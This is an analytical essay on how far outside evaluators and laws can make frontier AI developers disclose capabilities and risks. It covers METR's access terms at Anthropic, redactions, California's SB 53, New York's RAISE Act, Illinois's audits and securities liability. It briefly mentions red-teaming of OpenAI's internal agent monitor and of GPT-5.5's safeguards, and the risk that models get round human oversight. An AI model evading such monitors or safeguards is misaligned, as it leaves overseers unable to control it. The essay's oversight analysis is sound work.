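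Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but that a parliamentary committee could still see it in private.

Byrne's distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's stated worry is about rival developers and a committee of MPs is not building a frontier model. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that MPs would need expert help to interpret the figures. Those are reasons to limit who reads the report and where, but they don't obviously justify refusing everyone. Mowshowitz, who reluctantly accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report, wants the US Congress to demand the evidence by subpoena, which a company can decline less easily than a letter.

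### Evaluators who need an invitation

METR took no payment for the assessment, and Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations. Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, but METR used them mostly to analyse the data. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

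METR's main weakness is therefore its reliance on companies for access, not its funding. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. The terms Anthropic offered have varied a good deal.

| Work | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model | It could review and edit METR's summary |
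| Review of the risk report's section on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | It could veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of the pace of research, 5 November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | It could redact anything that was not public |
| Arrangement announced on 15 October 2026 | Access like that of employees, for six METR staff | It cannot veto publication, and can redact only certain kinds of information |

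For the September evaluation, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic edited it, and METR approved the final text, so readers can't tell from the summary what changed. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed more in the October review, where they said that Anthropic's feedback had led to small changes in wording and method but had not altered any conclusion.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the newer terms, which bar evaluators from owning shares in the company. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists examples of what the company can still redact, including customers' data, legally privileged material and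 information about its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are an improvement, but the comparison with banks is too flattering. A bank examiner has legal powers and can stay even if the bank objects, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Evaluators also need time and skill to use their access well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

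A made-up example shows how much an evaluator's dependence could matter. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 43% chance that a developer's claim is true, and an evaluator then confirms it. If the evaluator confirms 90% of true claims and only 10% of false ones, the outsider's belief should rise to 87%:

(0.43 × 0.9) / (0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.1) ≈ 0.87

If fear of losing access leads the evaluator to confirm 40% of false claims, the same calculation gives 63%. Confirmation from a timid evaluator is still evidence, but much weaker than confirmation from a fearless one. METR's record of criticising Anthropic suggests it is not especially timid.

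An evaluator may also find a problem and never learn whether the company fixed it. The UK's AI Security Institute broke an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards but could not verify the final one. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not confirmed this. Companies could remove this doubt with little effort by giving the evaluator the final version and a few more days to test it.

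### What the law makes developers reveal

American states have started to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days.

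SB 53 places limited requirements on models that a company uses only internally. The company's framework has to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. The company must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public doesn't receive the summaries, and the company need not announce that it has started using a more capable model, so a breakthrough that causes no incident can legally remain secret.

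The same law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably have covered Anthropic's sentence in August, since it matched the company's best estimate. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore check what was removed, which ordinary readers of METR's assessment cannot do.

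Only California's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, or about $1 million every eleven minutes. The fine alone would hardly deter a company of that size. An official finding that it had lied would probably hurt more, and the law makes such a finding more likely by protecting employees who report serious dangers.

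New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under the other two laws, officials mostly depend on what companies tell them. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this weakness by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike METR, these auditors will be there because the law requires companies to have them. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a financial reason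 to be lenient that METR does not have.

A year is also a long time between audits. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they would double more than three times from one audit to the next.

### What investors can sue over

American securities law provides much larger penalties than the AI laws do. If the registration statement for a share sale contains a material falsehood, or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought the shares can sue to recover their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to question a doubtful sentence before it goes in.

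If a company sold $20 billion of shares and the price fell by 5% when investors learned that a statement in the filing was false, the investors' claim could be about $1 billion. That is a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation, and it gives a company a stronger reason not to announce an ability its models don't have.

Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November 2026 shows both how strong this incentive is and how careful wording can limit it. The company said it had met its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

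This wording let the company say it had met the threshold without saying its August report was wrong. It also made the statement partly an opinion about the future. In a 2015 case about the company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be mistaken. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would want to know. Investors would have a weak case if Anthropic's progress slowed next year, but a stronger one if internal data in November had already contradicted the forecast.

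Investor law is better at deterring hype than at making companies reveal hidden abilities. If a company has built a better model than it admits, people who buy its shares will probably make money when the news comes out, so they have nothing to sue over. Companies also have no general duty to tell investors everything important as soon as they know it. A hidden danger is different because an accident or a ban could reduce the value of the shares. Even then, investor law compensates shareholders, and anyone who was harmed but owned no shares would need some other ground to sue.

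### Telling people sooner

Neither kind of law requires what Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed in Time in October 2024. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, they argued that a developer should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, even if the model is still in development. They also called for companies to publish the goals they train models to follow and their arguments that the models are safe, and for better whistleblower protection.

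Their first idea addresses information asymmetry more directly than any of the laws above. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to disclose the advance behind o1 in late 2023, ten months before it released the model. It could have described what the system could do without explaining how it worked. But usually only the company would know that it had something to report, and it could dispute what counted as major. The proposal's whistleblower protections are therefore important, since an employee may be the only person able to expose a company that stays silent.

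Security is the best reason to allow exceptions to a disclosure rule. A company that has just found a way to break widely used encryption should first tell the people who can repair the damage, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December. Thieves can also learn from an announcement which company is worth stealing from. A rule could therefore let companies delay a disclosure or make it to officials instead of the public.

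Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed some of the indicators and companies between editions. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index gives companies a reason to publish more, because they don't want to rank last. But it rewards them for disclosing information about their main products, so a company could score well while saying nothing about its unreleased models.

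In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on their internal progress. AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that the companies disagree about the unit of measurement and about how fast progress must be before they should slow down. Readers therefore can't use the figures to tell which company is progressing faster. But they can follow each company's figures over time, and would notice if one stopped publishing or changed its method just as the numbers became alarming.

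Such figures also need clear definitions. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos, a claim that Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* found hard to interpret. Taken literally, it would mean that the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings. The paper considered a gain of that size very unlikely. Publishing a figure every month doesn't make it more informative if nobody can interpret it, but an evaluator such as METR could check both the definition and the data behind it.

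### Whether outside checks would persuade the public

Americans like the idea of independent oversight. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent standards for AI, and respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts far more than AI companies. These answers show that people want outsiders to be involved, but not that they would believe a particular claim because an outsider had confirmed it.

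No published experiment seems to have tested whether outside checks make people more likely to believe AI developers' disclosures. Researchers could show people the same announcement with no outside check, with a check by an evaluator the company had invited, or with a check by an auditor required by law. They could also tell some participants that the company had redacted most of the evidence. If that detail cancelled the benefit of the check, companies would have a practical reason to redact less.

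Paul Slovic's older study of nuclear power suggests that inspection alone may not win much trust. The only good news that had a large effect on trust in that study was that a local board had the power to close the plant. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but it has no power to stop a training run.
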